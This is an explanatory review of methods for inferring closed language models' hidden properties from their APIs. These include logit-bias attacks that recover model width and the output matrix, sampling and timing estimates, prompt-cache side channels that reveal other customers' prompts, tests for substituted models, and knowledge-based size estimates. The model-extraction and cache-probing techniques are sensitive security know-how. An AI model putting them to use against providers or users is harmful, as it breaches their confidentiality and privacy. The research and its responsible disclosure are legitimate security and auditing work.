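All four attacks need logit bias. Carlini and colleagues point out in a blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), that Anthropic's models were not vulnerable because Anthropic had never offered logit bias.

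### Confirmed widths of OpenAI models

OpenAI allowed the researchers to try the method on five models it offered on 1 January 2024. They used the first approach in the table above, which was the cheapest and most precise.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering *W* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
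| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. The researchers published the first three because those models were deprecated and they thought disclosure would do no harm. OpenAI asked them not to publish the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models. They agreed and deleted the data, so the width they found for GPT-3.5 Turbo is not public.

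The researchers recovered the whole matrix *W* only for ada and babbage, for less than $20 in total. They did not extract the matrices of the other three models, to protect OpenAI's weights. After they aligned the recovered matrices with OpenAI's, the typical error per entry was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. On the open models, a random matrix would have been off by about 0.02. The $2,000 estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo in their summary applies to the Instruct version, and the chat version would have cost about four times as much.

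The researchers also used the logits of ada and babbage to infer how these models adjust their final vectors. Most language models rescale the final vector to a standard length before multiplying it by *W*. One common method, LayerNorm, first subtracts the average of the vector's entries, which removes one dimension. Another, RMSNorm, skips this subtraction. When the researchers subtracted the average logits over all prompts, the measured dimension of both models fell by one, which indicates LayerNorm. They had already deleted the GPT-3.5 data when they thought of this test.

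Carlini and colleagues say their method also applied to GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. They report neither model's width because they tested only models they had permission to test.

### What "up to symmetries" means

The researchers recovered *W* only "up to symmetries", which means that they found a whole family of matrices that would all produce the same outputs. In the toy model, a developer could double every number in the first column of *W* and halve the first entry of every *h* without changing any logit. More generally, for any invertible *d* × *d* matrix *G*,

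(W G)(G⁻¹ h) = W h

The earlier layers can be adjusted to produce G⁻¹h instead of *h*, so the two models give the same answer to every query. For babbage, *G* has 2,048², or about 4.2 million, unknown entries. To measure their error, the researchers had to choose the *G* that best aligned their matrix with the real one.

The rescaling of the final vector can reduce this uncertainty. If every *h* has the same length, the vectors all lie on a sphere, and multiplying them by *W* stretches the sphere into a many-dimensional ellipse. An outsider who finds the ellipse's shape can recover *W* except for a rotation, which roughly halves the number of unknowns. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) shows that the rotation must remain unknown because *W* and *h* can rotate together without changing any logit.

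Fitting the ellipse is impractical for large models because the number of arithmetic operations grows with the sixth power of the model's width. A width of 4,096 would require over 8 million complete sets of logits and about 5 × 10²¹ operations. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this step only on a Pythia model with 14 million parameters.

*W* is also a small part of a model, with about 2 per cent of the parameters in Llama 2 7B. The researchers saw no obvious way to recover the layers beneath it, because those layers include non-linear steps, which do not simply mix their inputs in fixed proportions. Khilar goes further and argues that the outputs do not contain enough information. In a proof of concept on a toy network, 87.5 per cent of the numbers in one inner matrix could change without affecting any output. Khilar leaves open whether anyone can prove the same for realistic models.

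### An independent estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, at the University of Southern California, independently had the same idea and had not agreed to withhold their result. For *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), they collected nearly 6,000 sets of outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 in February 2024. They estimated that such a measurement would cost under $1,000.

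They rebuilt the outputs in much the same way as Carlini and colleagues, by comparing biased tokens with the most likely one. But OpenAI's API could return slightly different probabilities for the same query, perhaps because OpenAI ran several copies of the model on different hardware. Combining inconsistent answers would introduce errors that looked like extra dimensions. The researchers therefore left the two most likely tokens unbiased in every query. Biasing other tokens does not change the difference between these two tokens' log-probabilities, so the researchers could use that difference to identify which answers could be combined.

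The singular values fell sharply between the 4,600th and the 4,650th, but Finlayson and colleagues guessed that the true width was 4,096. Developers often choose powers of two, such as 4,096, and faulty outputs would make the width appear larger than it is, since each one can add a dimension. For the true width to be 4,096, however, at least 504 of the outputs, or about one in twelve, would have to be faulty.

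The measurement fits other widths better than 4,096. For example, 4,608 is 9 × 512 and lies inside the measured range, and Google later used it as the width of an open model, Gemma 2 27B. The estimate of about 4,096 is therefore an informed guess, while the upper limit of roughly 4,650 has more direct support. Finlayson and colleagues had checked their method on open Pythia models and found the exact width each time, but the widest of these was only 1,024.

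OpenAI's confirmation of the other study shows that this kind of measurement can give the exact width of a GPT-3.5 model. It does not settle the matter, because it concerned an earlier version, gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, and OpenAI could have changed the width afterwards. Carlini and colleagues also validated their method on much wider open models. Their evidence is stronger in every respect, except that they could not publish the width.

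Carlini and colleagues treated the leak as a security flaw and warned the affected companies in December 2023, before publication. Finlayson and colleagues thought that companies had little to lose from it and that customers could use it to check what they were paying for. Google and OpenAI restricted their APIs. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that neither method works without logit bias, and they introduce one that does in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*.

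### The output space as a signature

Finlayson and colleagues proposed identifying a model by its image, which is their term for the set of all logits the model can produce. In the toy model, the image is a flat plane within a five-dimensional space. Two large models are very unlikely to have the same image, and even a little further training changes a model's image.

An outsider can find a model's image by collecting as many independent sets of outputs as the model has dimensions. Any later output from the same model must be a mixture of these, so the outsider can test an output by finding the closest mixture and measuring the difference between the two. The researchers tried this on Pythia 70M, whose developers published many versions saved during training. An output from the version saved at step 120,000 fitted that version's image almost perfectly, but not the images of the versions before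 and after it. The test does not require the prompt that produced the output.

This lets outsiders distinguish several kinds of unannounced change to a closed model:

| Logits for the same prompt | Image | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No update |
| Different | Same | A new hidden prompt, or further training that left *W* unchanged |
| Different | Different | Further training of the whole model |

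An outsider could thus detect a change to an operator's system prompt without recovering any of its text, although partial retraining could produce the same result. An outsider could also check whether a company was selling an open model under its own name. A match would be strong evidence, but the lack of one would prove little, because slight further training would change the image. Finlayson and colleagues demonstrated the idea on open models and did not report tracking a commercial API over time.

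An outsider who knows the image can also collect further outputs with fewer queries. As with prompt C in the toy example, they need only as many logits as the model has dimensions, and can calculate the rest. For a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, this would reduce the queries per prompt from at least 20,000 to about 800.

The same property makes the signature easy to forge, since anyone who knows the image can invent logits that lie within it. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) proposed using the ellipse instead. They adjusted outputs from several open models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 8B, to lie within the other models' images. The outputs were still several orders of magnitude closer to the ellipse of the model that produced them. A forger would first have to estimate the ellipse, which is impractical for a large model by any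 method the researchers know of. But the same difficulty keeps outsiders from checking outputs against a closed model's ellipse unless the developer shares the details of the model's final layer.

### From width to size

Even with an exact width, estimating a model's size requires assuming a number of layers, which remains unknown. If GPT-3.5 Turbo was a dense model, meaning that every token passed through all its parameters, the number of parameters in its layers is usually estimated as 12 × layers × width². With a width of 4,096, that gives 4.8 billion parameters for 24 layers, 6.4 billion for 32, the number in Llama 2 7B, and 16.1 billion for 80. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the token table and *W* would together add about 0.8 billion. If the width was 4,608 instead, 32 layers would hold 8.2 billion.

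Finlayson and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's model has about 7 billion active parameters because most known models with a width of 4,096 are about that size, and unusually deep or shallow ones often perform worse. This is a reasonable first guess, but it assumes OpenAI made conventional design choices. Gemma 2 27B, for example, has 46 layers and a width of 4,608, so the usual estimate from depth and width would be 11.7 billion parameters in its layers. The actual number is about 26 billion because Google gave the model unusually large feed-forward blocks.

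Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of total size could be much further off if the model is a mixture of experts. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral, has the same width and number of layers as Llama 2 7B, but about 47 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. The number of experts doesn't affect the dimension of the logits, so neither method can detect it.

A company could also disguise its model's width. Carlini and colleagues added columns to GPT-2 Small's matrix and fed them random noise too weak to noticeably affect the model's predictions. The singular values then indicated a width of 1,024 instead of 768. OpenAI's confirmation rules this out for the five models in that study, but an outsider who measures another model lacks that confirmation.

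## Inference under restricted access: sampling, timing and model identifiers

The 2024 measurements of width depended on logit bias. Ellis and colleagues worked out what an outsider can still learn from an API that lacks it and returns only the log-probability of each token it outputs. They say most commercial providers now offer no more than this. Their method, NightVision, estimates a model's width by sampling the same prompts many times. It then uses response times to estimate the model's depth (the number of layers) and its parameter count.

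### Width from repeated sampling

The softmax bottleneck remains when a company restricts its API, so a complete table of log-probabilities, with a row for each prompt and a column for each token, would still reveal the model's width. But the restricted API returns a token's log-probability only when the model samples that token, so an outsider has to send each prompt repeatedly until enough of the same tokens have appeared for every prompt.

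Most prompts are little use for this because a few tokens hold nearly all the probability. Ellis and colleagues therefore search for prompts that many different tokens could plausibly follow, using strings of five random characters from emoji, Braille, Arabic, mathematical symbols and other sets. They also raise the temperature, the number that every logit is divided by before the softmax, to 2, which they say is the maximum on most current APIs. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities without changing the number of independent patterns in the table. In one of their examples, the 100 most likely tokens after a good prompt held 68 per cent of the probability at the normal temperature and 14 per cent at a temperature of 2. After a poor prompt, they held 95 per cent and 34 per cent.

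If a token has probability *p* after every prompt, the chance that it comes up at least once in *N* attempts under each of *D* prompts is

P(token appears under all prompts) = (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ)ᴰ

Suppose all 100,000 tokens in a vocabulary are equally likely and the outsider uses 20,000 prompts, as Ellis and colleagues did. With 800,000 samples per prompt, only about 120 tokens would appear under every prompt, compared with about 40,000 tokens with a million samples. The outsider needs more shared tokens than the model has dimensions, so taking slightly too few samples can make the data almost useless. In practice, the researchers lower the requirement by discarding some prompts. Their program deletes whichever row or column of the table has the largest share of gaps and repeats until no gaps remain.

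The resulting table is harder to interpret than the ones Carlini and colleagues built in 2024, because the equivalents of their singular values decline gradually into rounding noise instead of dropping sharply at the true width. The program therefore narrows the search to the region where the pattern of decline changes, finds the sharpest bend there, and rounds the result up to a multiple of 128, because developers usually choose such widths.

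For OLMo 3 7B, an open model with a width of 4,096, the bracket ran from 3,585 to 4,730, and the bend was very close to the true width. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same width, the bracket ran from 1,655 to 3,077, so the estimate was bound to be too low, even with a million samples per prompt. In such cases the result is at best a lower limit on the width, but an outsider who does not know the true width could easily mistake it for an estimate.

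### Depth and size from response time

Before a model can write its first token, it has to process the whole prompt, a stage called prefill. In most models, attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so for very long prompts the work grows with the square of the prompt's length. If a user asks for only one token of output, the response time is roughly

T ≈ β L ℓ² d + α

where ℓ is the length of the prompt in tokens, *L* is the number of layers, *d* is the width, β depends on the speed of the hardware and software, and α is a fixed delay. Ellis and colleagues find β and α by timing open models whose depth and width they know. They then time the target model on prompts of different lengths. The rate at which the response time rises with ℓ² gives the product of depth and width, and dividing by the estimated width gives the depth. If the product is 131,072 and the width is 4,096,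 for example, the model has 32 layers.

To get from depth and width to size, they assume that the model is built like Meta's Llama models. With their default proportions and a vocabulary of *V* tokens, the parameter count is about

P ≈ 2 V d + 13 L d²

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. The formula gives 1.05 billion parameters for the token table and output matrix and 6.98 billion for the layers. The total is 8.03 billion, which matches the model's actual size.

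The response time fixes the product of depth and width, so an error in the width is partly offset by an opposite error in the depth. If the width is 20 per cent too low, the depth comes out 25 per cent too high, and the estimate of the layers' parameters is 20 per cent too low. With the correct depth, the same width error would make that estimate 36 per cent too low.

### Accuracy on open models

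Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision on 32 open models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters. Its estimates of width were off by 23 per cent on average. They were exactly right for 4 models and within 10 per cent for 12. The average error was only 9 per cent for mixture-of-experts models, while the worst errors for dense models were between 49 and 64 per cent.

For models with at least three billion parameters, the average errors in estimated depth and parameter count were no more than about 53 per cent, but only when the researchers supplied the true width. When they used NightVision's own width estimates for a group of larger models, the average error in parameter count was about 65 per cent. Results varied widely between models. The error in parameter count was about 14 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, but often more than 100 per cent for models below three billion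 parameters, because prefill takes up too little of their response time.

The researchers did not test any closed model, and these errors are probably smaller than an outsider should expect because of how the experiments were set up. None of the test models was wider than 4,096. The researchers ran the models on their own machines and timed one request at a time, whereas a commercial server handles many users at once. They also used the true proportions of a model's layers when they knew them, but an outsider would have to use the default values.

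Hardware is another difficulty because β must match the machines that run the target model. Ellis and colleagues devised a correction and tested it on two types of Nvidia chip, with errors similar to those on a single type. But the correction requires timings for several models on the target's hardware. If only the target were available there, the formula would return a typical depth for the reference models, whatever the target's real depth. Unusual model designs also cause errors. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models did not fit the same line as the others because the computation in many of their layers does not grow with the square of the prompt's length.

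NightVision has been checked against models with known properties, but only ones that are small by commercial standards. It has not yet established anything about a closed model.

### The price of an estimate

Ellis and colleagues found that NightVision needs more than 200 billion tokens for a model with billions of parameters. Each query uses about 40 tokens, including one output token. That is about five billion queries, which would take 58 days at a thousand queries per second.

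At March 2026 API prices, 200 billion tokens would cost roughly $560,000 for GPT-5.4 and $1.1 million for Claude Opus 4.6, assuming that the API returned the log-probability the method needs. The median budget in the experiments was twice as large. GPT-5.4 then cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $5 and $25, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026).

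Carlini and colleagues found the exact widths of two GPT-3.5 models for $200 and $800. NightVision would cost roughly 700 to 5,500 times as much and give a less accurate answer. Ellis and colleagues report a much smaller ratio, with NightVision using 12 to 190 times as many tokens. But they compare it with a slower version of the 2024 attack, in which the API returns only the top token's log-probability, and they include only the 23 cases in which NightVision came within 30 per cent of the true width.

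Sampling accounts for almost all of this expense. The timing measurements take 10 million tokens, which cost about $25 at GPT-5.4's input price, so anyone who already knew a model's width could estimate its depth for about that much.

### Timing evidence from caches

Response times can also show whether a provider has processed similar text before. As a model reads a prompt, it calculates vectors for each token that later tokens use in attention. Many providers store these vectors for a while, a practice called prompt caching. When a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, the software reuses the stored vectors for that text, and the reply starts sooner. A cache would distort NightVision's measurements, since Ellis and colleagues built their long prompts by repeating one passage.

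Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, devised a statistical test for caching. They used prompts of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else was likely to have sent. To try to produce a cache hit, one user sent a prompt up to 25 times, and then either the same user or another one sent a prompt that shared its first 95 per cent. To produce a miss, they sent a fresh random prompt. They collected 250 response times of each kind in random order. If the provider does not cache prompts, both sets of times come from the same distribution:

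H₀: D(hit) = D(miss)

They compared the two sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between the shares of responses that have arrived by any given moment. Suppose that 60 per cent of the responses to attempted hits arrive within half a second, compared with 10 per cent of the responses to misses. The gap is then 0.5. With *n* times in each set, the probability of a gap of at least *G* in the expected direction without caching is approximately

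p ≈ exp(−n G²)

With 250 timings in each set, the probability of a gap of at least 0.5 arising by chance is about 7 × 10⁻²⁸. Gu and colleagues required a probability below 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.27, and made the threshold stricter when they ran several tests, so false alarms were extremely unlikely. Testing a chat model cost between $1.69 and $8.44 when the first user sent each prompt 25 times.

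Researchers tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 and detected caching at eight. Seven shared a cache among all their customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. OpenAI did this for an embedding model, text-embedding-3-small, but shared GPT-4o mini's cache only within each customer's organisation, as Anthropic did for Claude 3 Haiku. Both companies had documented this organisation-level sharing, so these two results also confirm that the test works.

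However, the test can miss caching. DeepSeek's API reported that the researchers' prompts had hit its cache, but the response times were no different. Finding no timing difference at the other providers is therefore weak evidence that they did not cache prompts.

A shared cache is a privacy problem because an outsider can test whether another customer has recently sent a prompt with a particular beginning. Gu and colleagues could not reconstruct an unknown prompt, because one wrong token breaks the match and each guess may itself enter the cache and spoil later measurements. At least five providers made changes after the researchers warned them, and OpenAI stopped sharing the embedding model's cache between organisations, so the results describe the services as of late 2024.

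### The architecture of an OpenAI embedding model

The same timings revealed something about how OpenAI's embedding model works. An embedding model turns a text into a single vector, which programs use to find texts with similar meanings. Developers mainly build such models as encoders or decoders. In an encoder, each token attends to every other token, so a change at the end of the text alters the calculations for the beginning. In a decoder, each token attends only to earlier ones, so the calculations for the beginning stay the same whatever follows.

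A provider can reuse the stored beginning of a prompt with a different ending only if the model is a decoder. Gu and colleagues detected this kind of reuse in text-embedding-3-small. Changing the ending changed the returned vector, which ruled out that OpenAI was returning a stored answer. They concluded that the model is a decoder-only transformer, a detail OpenAI had not published. The argument assumes that the model is a transformer, which is very likely, and OpenAI has not publicly confirmed the conclusion.

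When the researchers sent an identical prompt several times, the vectors returned in fast responses usually differed from the normal ones by about 0.0001 or less in each entry. Gu and colleagues suspect that OpenAI stored the cached vectors with fewer digits of precision. Some slow responses differed in another way, perhaps because they came from a different type of chip. The researchers also had to send prompts to this model 25 times before they could detect caching, which may mean that OpenAI spread requests over several servers with separate caches. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers could not check them independently.

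### Detecting a substituted model

Customers often want to know whether an API runs the model its provider advertises. A provider can save money by quantizing the model (storing its weights with fewer bits) or by substituting a cheaper one. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a test that needs only the text the API returns. They send the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, sample several replies from each, and check whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

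They score two replies to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they match, and then calculate

distance = (average match within set 1) + (average match within set 2) − 2 × (average match between sets)

Suppose the trusted copy returns "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the API returns "a dog sat" and "a dog ran". Within each set, the replies match at two of the three positions. Between the sets, they match at an average of 0.5 positions. The distance is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5, or 3. If both sets came from the same model, the distance would be close to zero on average. One can test whether a distance is larger than chance would produce by shuffling the replies between the two sets many times and recalculating it each time.

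Gao and colleagues tried this on open models they had altered themselves. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies per prompt, the test detected quantization and watermarking in a median of 77.4 per cent of trials, with the false-alarm rate set at 5 per cent. It detected every substitution between unrelated models. It was less reliable for closely related models such as Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, which it told apart in 75 per cent of trials.

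"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024 (an endpoint is one provider's version of a model). Eleven produced outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had published, including all four of Perplexity's endpoints and three of Amazon Bedrock's. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

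Quantization, a mistake in the sampling software or different settings could each cause a failed test, so a failure does not show what the provider changed or that it meant to deceive anyone. Perplexity's replies, for instance, varied less than they should have at the requested temperature. Percy Liang, who worked on this study and the caching audit, co-founded Together AI, a provider whose endpoints passed every test of model equality. Both papers disclose his connection to the company and state that nobody shared the results with it before publication.

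For a closed model, researchers can use the developer's own API as the trusted copy. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. At one of them, the models sold as GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 gave answers to mathematics and science questions that differed significantly from those of OpenAI's API. LLMmap, which identifies models from their replies, gave broadly similar results. Substitution is more likely when both methods point to it, but a service that passes may still have changed the model in ways that the chosen questions do not reveal.

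Customers can also use an earlier sample from the same API as the reference, to detect an unannounced update. Because the test measures a distance, Gao and colleagues also used it to compare 13 models, including five closed ones from OpenAI. Models from the same family were usually closer to each other than to unrelated models of the same size. Llama 3 and 3.1 were close, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and a preview of GPT-4 were not. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that OpenAI used different training data or procedures for the two. The evidence is only suggestive, since many features of a model affect its wording.

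The test is a poor way to find out whether a company has built its model on someone else's, because even brief further training changes the outputs. Gao and colleagues could often distinguish Llama 3 8B from a copy that had been further trained with a single pass through 1,000 examples. A model that a company has trained extensively would therefore differ from its base, and outsiders would need other evidence to connect the two.

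### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

In March 2026, Cursor, the company behind the programming tool of the same name, launched a coding model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had started from another company's model. Within hours, a developer known as Fynn found evidence of this by passing the tool's traffic through a local proxy, a program that lets its user inspect messages between an application and a server. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a request contained the model's identifier in plain text.

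Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy* reported the identifier as "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". The first part points to Kimi K2.5, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released in January, and "rl" presumably stands for reinforcement learning. An identifier is a label chosen by an engineer, so it may be out of date or misleading, and a company can change it without changing the model. But Cursor had no obvious reason to name another developer's model in its internal labels unless it was using that model.

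Both companies soon confirmed the connection. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, acknowledged that Composer 2 had started from an open-source base, and Aman Sanger, a co-founder, said the company should have mentioned Kimi in its announcement. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said Cursor had access to Kimi K2.5 through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a hosting company. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) then named Kimi K2.5 as the base.

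After a leaked label led outsiders to Kimi K2.5 as the base of Composer 2, they could estimate the model's size far more precisely than timing or sampling would have allowed. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Cursor trained it further on code and then with reinforcement learning, but such training changes the values of parameters, not their number. The company also added layers that predict several tokens at once to speed up the product, so Composer 2's exact count is slightly higher.

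The identifier could not show how much of the finished model was Cursor's work. Robinson said only about a quarter of the compute had gone into the base, which would mean Cursor used about three times as much as Moonshot. This is the company's own figure, and it does not measure how much each stage of training contributed to the model's abilities. Composer 2.5, the successor Cursor released in May 2026, starts from the same version of Kimi K2.5, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), so its size should be about the same.

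## Estimating parameter counts from what a model knows

The label that leaked from Cursor's software revealed Composer 2's size only because it named an open model. No such clue exists for most closed models. In 2026, two researchers independently tried to estimate a model's size from what it has stored, one by asking obscure factual questions and the other by having models continue famous texts. Both methods need only ordinary text queries and do not depend on prices, speed or hardware, but their estimates for the same model can differ by more than a factor of ten.

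### Why knowledge depends on size

A language model can often solve a mathematics problem it has never seen, but it cannot work out the year an obscure college opened, so it must either recall the year from training or guess. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) uses this difference to estimate the parameter counts of closed models.

Bits measure storage, and one bit is enough to record a choice between two equally likely possibilities. If a college could have opened in any of about 500 years, recording the right one takes about 9 bits. In experiments that Li cites, language models could store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so storing one founding year takes the capacity of two to five parameters.

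Researchers can infer almost nothing about a commercial model's size from this limit alone, because the answers to all 1,400 of Li's questions, at 9 bits each, would fit into about 6,300 parameters. The estimates instead treat the questions as a sample of everything a model might know. Models learn facts that appear often in the training text more readily than rare ones, and larger models retain more of the rare ones. A researcher can measure how scores rise with size on open models, then use a closed model's score to estimate its size. The storage limit explains why this might work, but the estimates depend on the calibration against open models.

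### A quiz in seven tiers

Li, who works at the start-up Pine AI, sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200 according to which of six reference models could answer them. A question belongs to a tier if that tier's reference model answers it correctly and the previous tier's model does not. Tier 7 holds questions that none of the six could answer.

| Tier | Reference model and parameters | Example |
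|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | What is the capital of Norway? |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | Who composed the *Enigma Variations*? |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | In what year was Hunan Normal University founded? |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | In what year was Lawrence Heritage State Park founded? |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | In what year was the town of Eliot in York County, Maine founded? |
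| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, undisclosed | In what year was Museu da Misericórdia founded? |
| 7 | None | In what country is the mountain Tadekho Hill located? |

GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions, but few were hard, because it could only use facts it has learned. About 82 per cent of them fell in the two easiest tiers, whatever difficulty Li requested. Li took another 557 from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and 345 from records of computer scientists' publications. Most of the remaining 97 were written by hand. For full credit on a question about a scientist, a model must name the person's field and a paper, system, institution or co-author. Naming only the field earns half a point. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, marks the answers.

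In the revised version of July 2026, a model's score *A* is its share of correct answers, averaged over the seven tiers. Li fitted a straight line to the scores of 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

A = 0.159 log₁₀ N + 0.242

Here *N* is the number of parameters in billions, so each tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 percentage points. Turning the equation around gives an estimate for a model of unknown size:

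N = 10^((A − 0.242) / 0.159)

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82.6 per cent. The exponent is therefore 0.584 / 0.159, or 3.67, which gives an estimate of about 4,700 billion (4.7 trillion) parameters.

Small changes in the score change the estimate a lot. One extra percentage point, which is about 13 questions, raises the estimated parameter count by about 16 per cent (a factor of 10^(0.01/0.159)), and five extra points double it.

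The line accounts for 91 per cent of the variation in the open models' scores. To test its predictions, Li left out each model in turn, refitted the line to the others and used it to estimate the omitted model's size. The estimate was typically off by a factor of 1.48, and 72 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of two. The 90 per cent prediction interval runs from about a third of the estimate to about three times the estimate.

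That interval is probably too narrow for closed models. Li excluded open models that refused an abnormal number of questions or that later training had damaged, and an outsider cannot tell whether a closed model has either problem. One company's further-trained version of DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion parameters, but its score implies 8 billion.

### The dispute over GPT-5.5

In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, Li estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters, with an interval of 3.2 to 28.7 trillion. In that version, Li gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, to penalise guessing.

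Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan reran the code and found that it did not match the paper. Whenever a model's average for a tier fell below zero, the code raised it to zero, but the paper said the scores had no such floor.

The floor matters because small models tend to guess at hard questions. Suppose a small model scores 1 on the easiest tier and 0.6 on the next, then guesses on the other five and gets 90% of those answers wrong. It scores −0.8 on each of those five tiers, so its overall average is −0.34. The floor raises those five scores to zero and the average to 0.23. It doesn't change the score of a large model that is above zero in every tier, so it narrows the gap between small and large models and flattens the fitted line.

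On a flatter line, the same difference in score corresponds to a larger difference in size. In the revised data, with one point deducted for each wrong answer, the line rises by 16.5 percentage points per tenfold increase in size with the floor and by 29.5 without it. A closed model that scores 10 points above an open one is therefore estimated to be about 4.0 times as large with the floor and 2.2 times as large without it.

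Sturgeon and Chan also removed 131 questions that were ambiguous or had wrong answers, many of them about researchers who share a name with someone else. With both corrections, their estimate for GPT-5.5 was about 1.5 trillion parameters, with an interval of 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. They took the sharp drop as evidence that the estimates depended too much on choices of method, and did not claim that the new figure was the model's true size.

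Li agreed in a signed reply, explaining that an AI agent had produced the paper, code and data in about four days and that nobody had reviewed them before publication. Removing the floor alone reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 without reasoning from 8.8 to 1.9 trillion parameters. When Li also varied the penalty and fitted the line only to mixture-of-experts models, the estimates ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion. Li concluded that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models" and that giving a single figure for any of them had been a mistake.

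The revised version does not penalize wrong answers, so no tier can score below zero and a floor makes no difference. Li also removed 89 questions after searching for shared names and unclear labels. The new estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. This interval includes the original estimate and extends down to about the critics' figure, so the revision does not show that either was wrong.

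Dropping the penalty removes one way to adjust the result, but it does not prove that the new rule is right. With a penalty of a quarter of a point, the line fits the open models slightly better, and the estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.1 trillion parameters with the floor and 3.0 trillion without it. The estimate also varies when the scoring rule stays the same. Under the no-penalty rule, it fell from 7.6 trillion in Li's reply to 4.7 trillion. Removing the ambiguous questions changed individual estimates by less than 5 per cent, so most of the fall must have another cause, perhaps the changes to the set of open models.

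### Findings that held up

Li's evidence about open models is much stronger than the estimates for closed ones. Li found that newer open models store no more of these facts than older ones of the same size. In the revised data, scores at a given size rise by 0.13 percentage points a month, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of −0.04 to 0.33. If models had become more efficient at storing facts as quickly as they have at general tests, scores would have risen by about 1.3 points a month. Sturgeon and Chan checked the original version of this result in several ways, with and without the floor, and it held each time.

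If scores at a given size rose over time, a line fitted to models released since 2023 would quickly become a poor guide to the size of newer ones. Li found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, do rise at a given size, by about 2 points a month. Anyone who used that test to estimate size would mistake better training for more parameters.

Li also found that a mixture-of-experts model's score depends more on its total parameters than on its active ones. Total parameters account for 67 per cent of the variation in these models' scores and active parameters for 41 per cent. The gap is partly due to the sample, because most of the open models have between about 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and such a narrow range weakens the correlation with score. In the first version of the data, the typical error was a factor of 1.49 with total parameters and 1.69 with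 active ones. Still, it is reasonable to read Li's estimates as total counts.

Wrong answers can show whether two models are related, since independently trained models rarely give the same false founding year. Li looked at questions from tiers 5 and 6 that both models in a pair got wrong. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer 56 per cent of the time, which suggests that they share weights. The rate was below 10 per cent for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and for later pairs of consecutive releases. OpenAI may therefore have retrained the model or changed it substantially between these releases.

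The samples are too small to establish whether two models share weights. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 gave the same wrong answer to 89 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, which fits Anthropic's description of 4.1 as an update made after the main training, but there were only nine such questions. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 gave the same wrong answer to 38 per cent of 21 such questions, above the 30 per cent that Li treats as a sign of shared weights. Rival companies are very unlikely to share weights, so the threshold can produce false positives.

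### Next words of famous texts

Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, tested how well models remember 37 widely copied texts, including *Hamlet*, the Bible, *Alice in Wonderland* and the US Constitution. Any large collection of web text should contain many copies of these works. If all developers trained on them to a similar extent, differences in recall should mostly reflect model size.

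The program takes a fragment from a random place in a text and prompts the model for the next word. It uses 100 fragments at each of six lengths, from 4 to 24 words. Because models respond differently to different wordings, it words each question in five ways and counts the answer as correct if any reply is right. It does the same with four obscure recent texts to also calculate how much better a model does on a famous text than on an unfamiliar one. Testing one model takes 123,000 queries.

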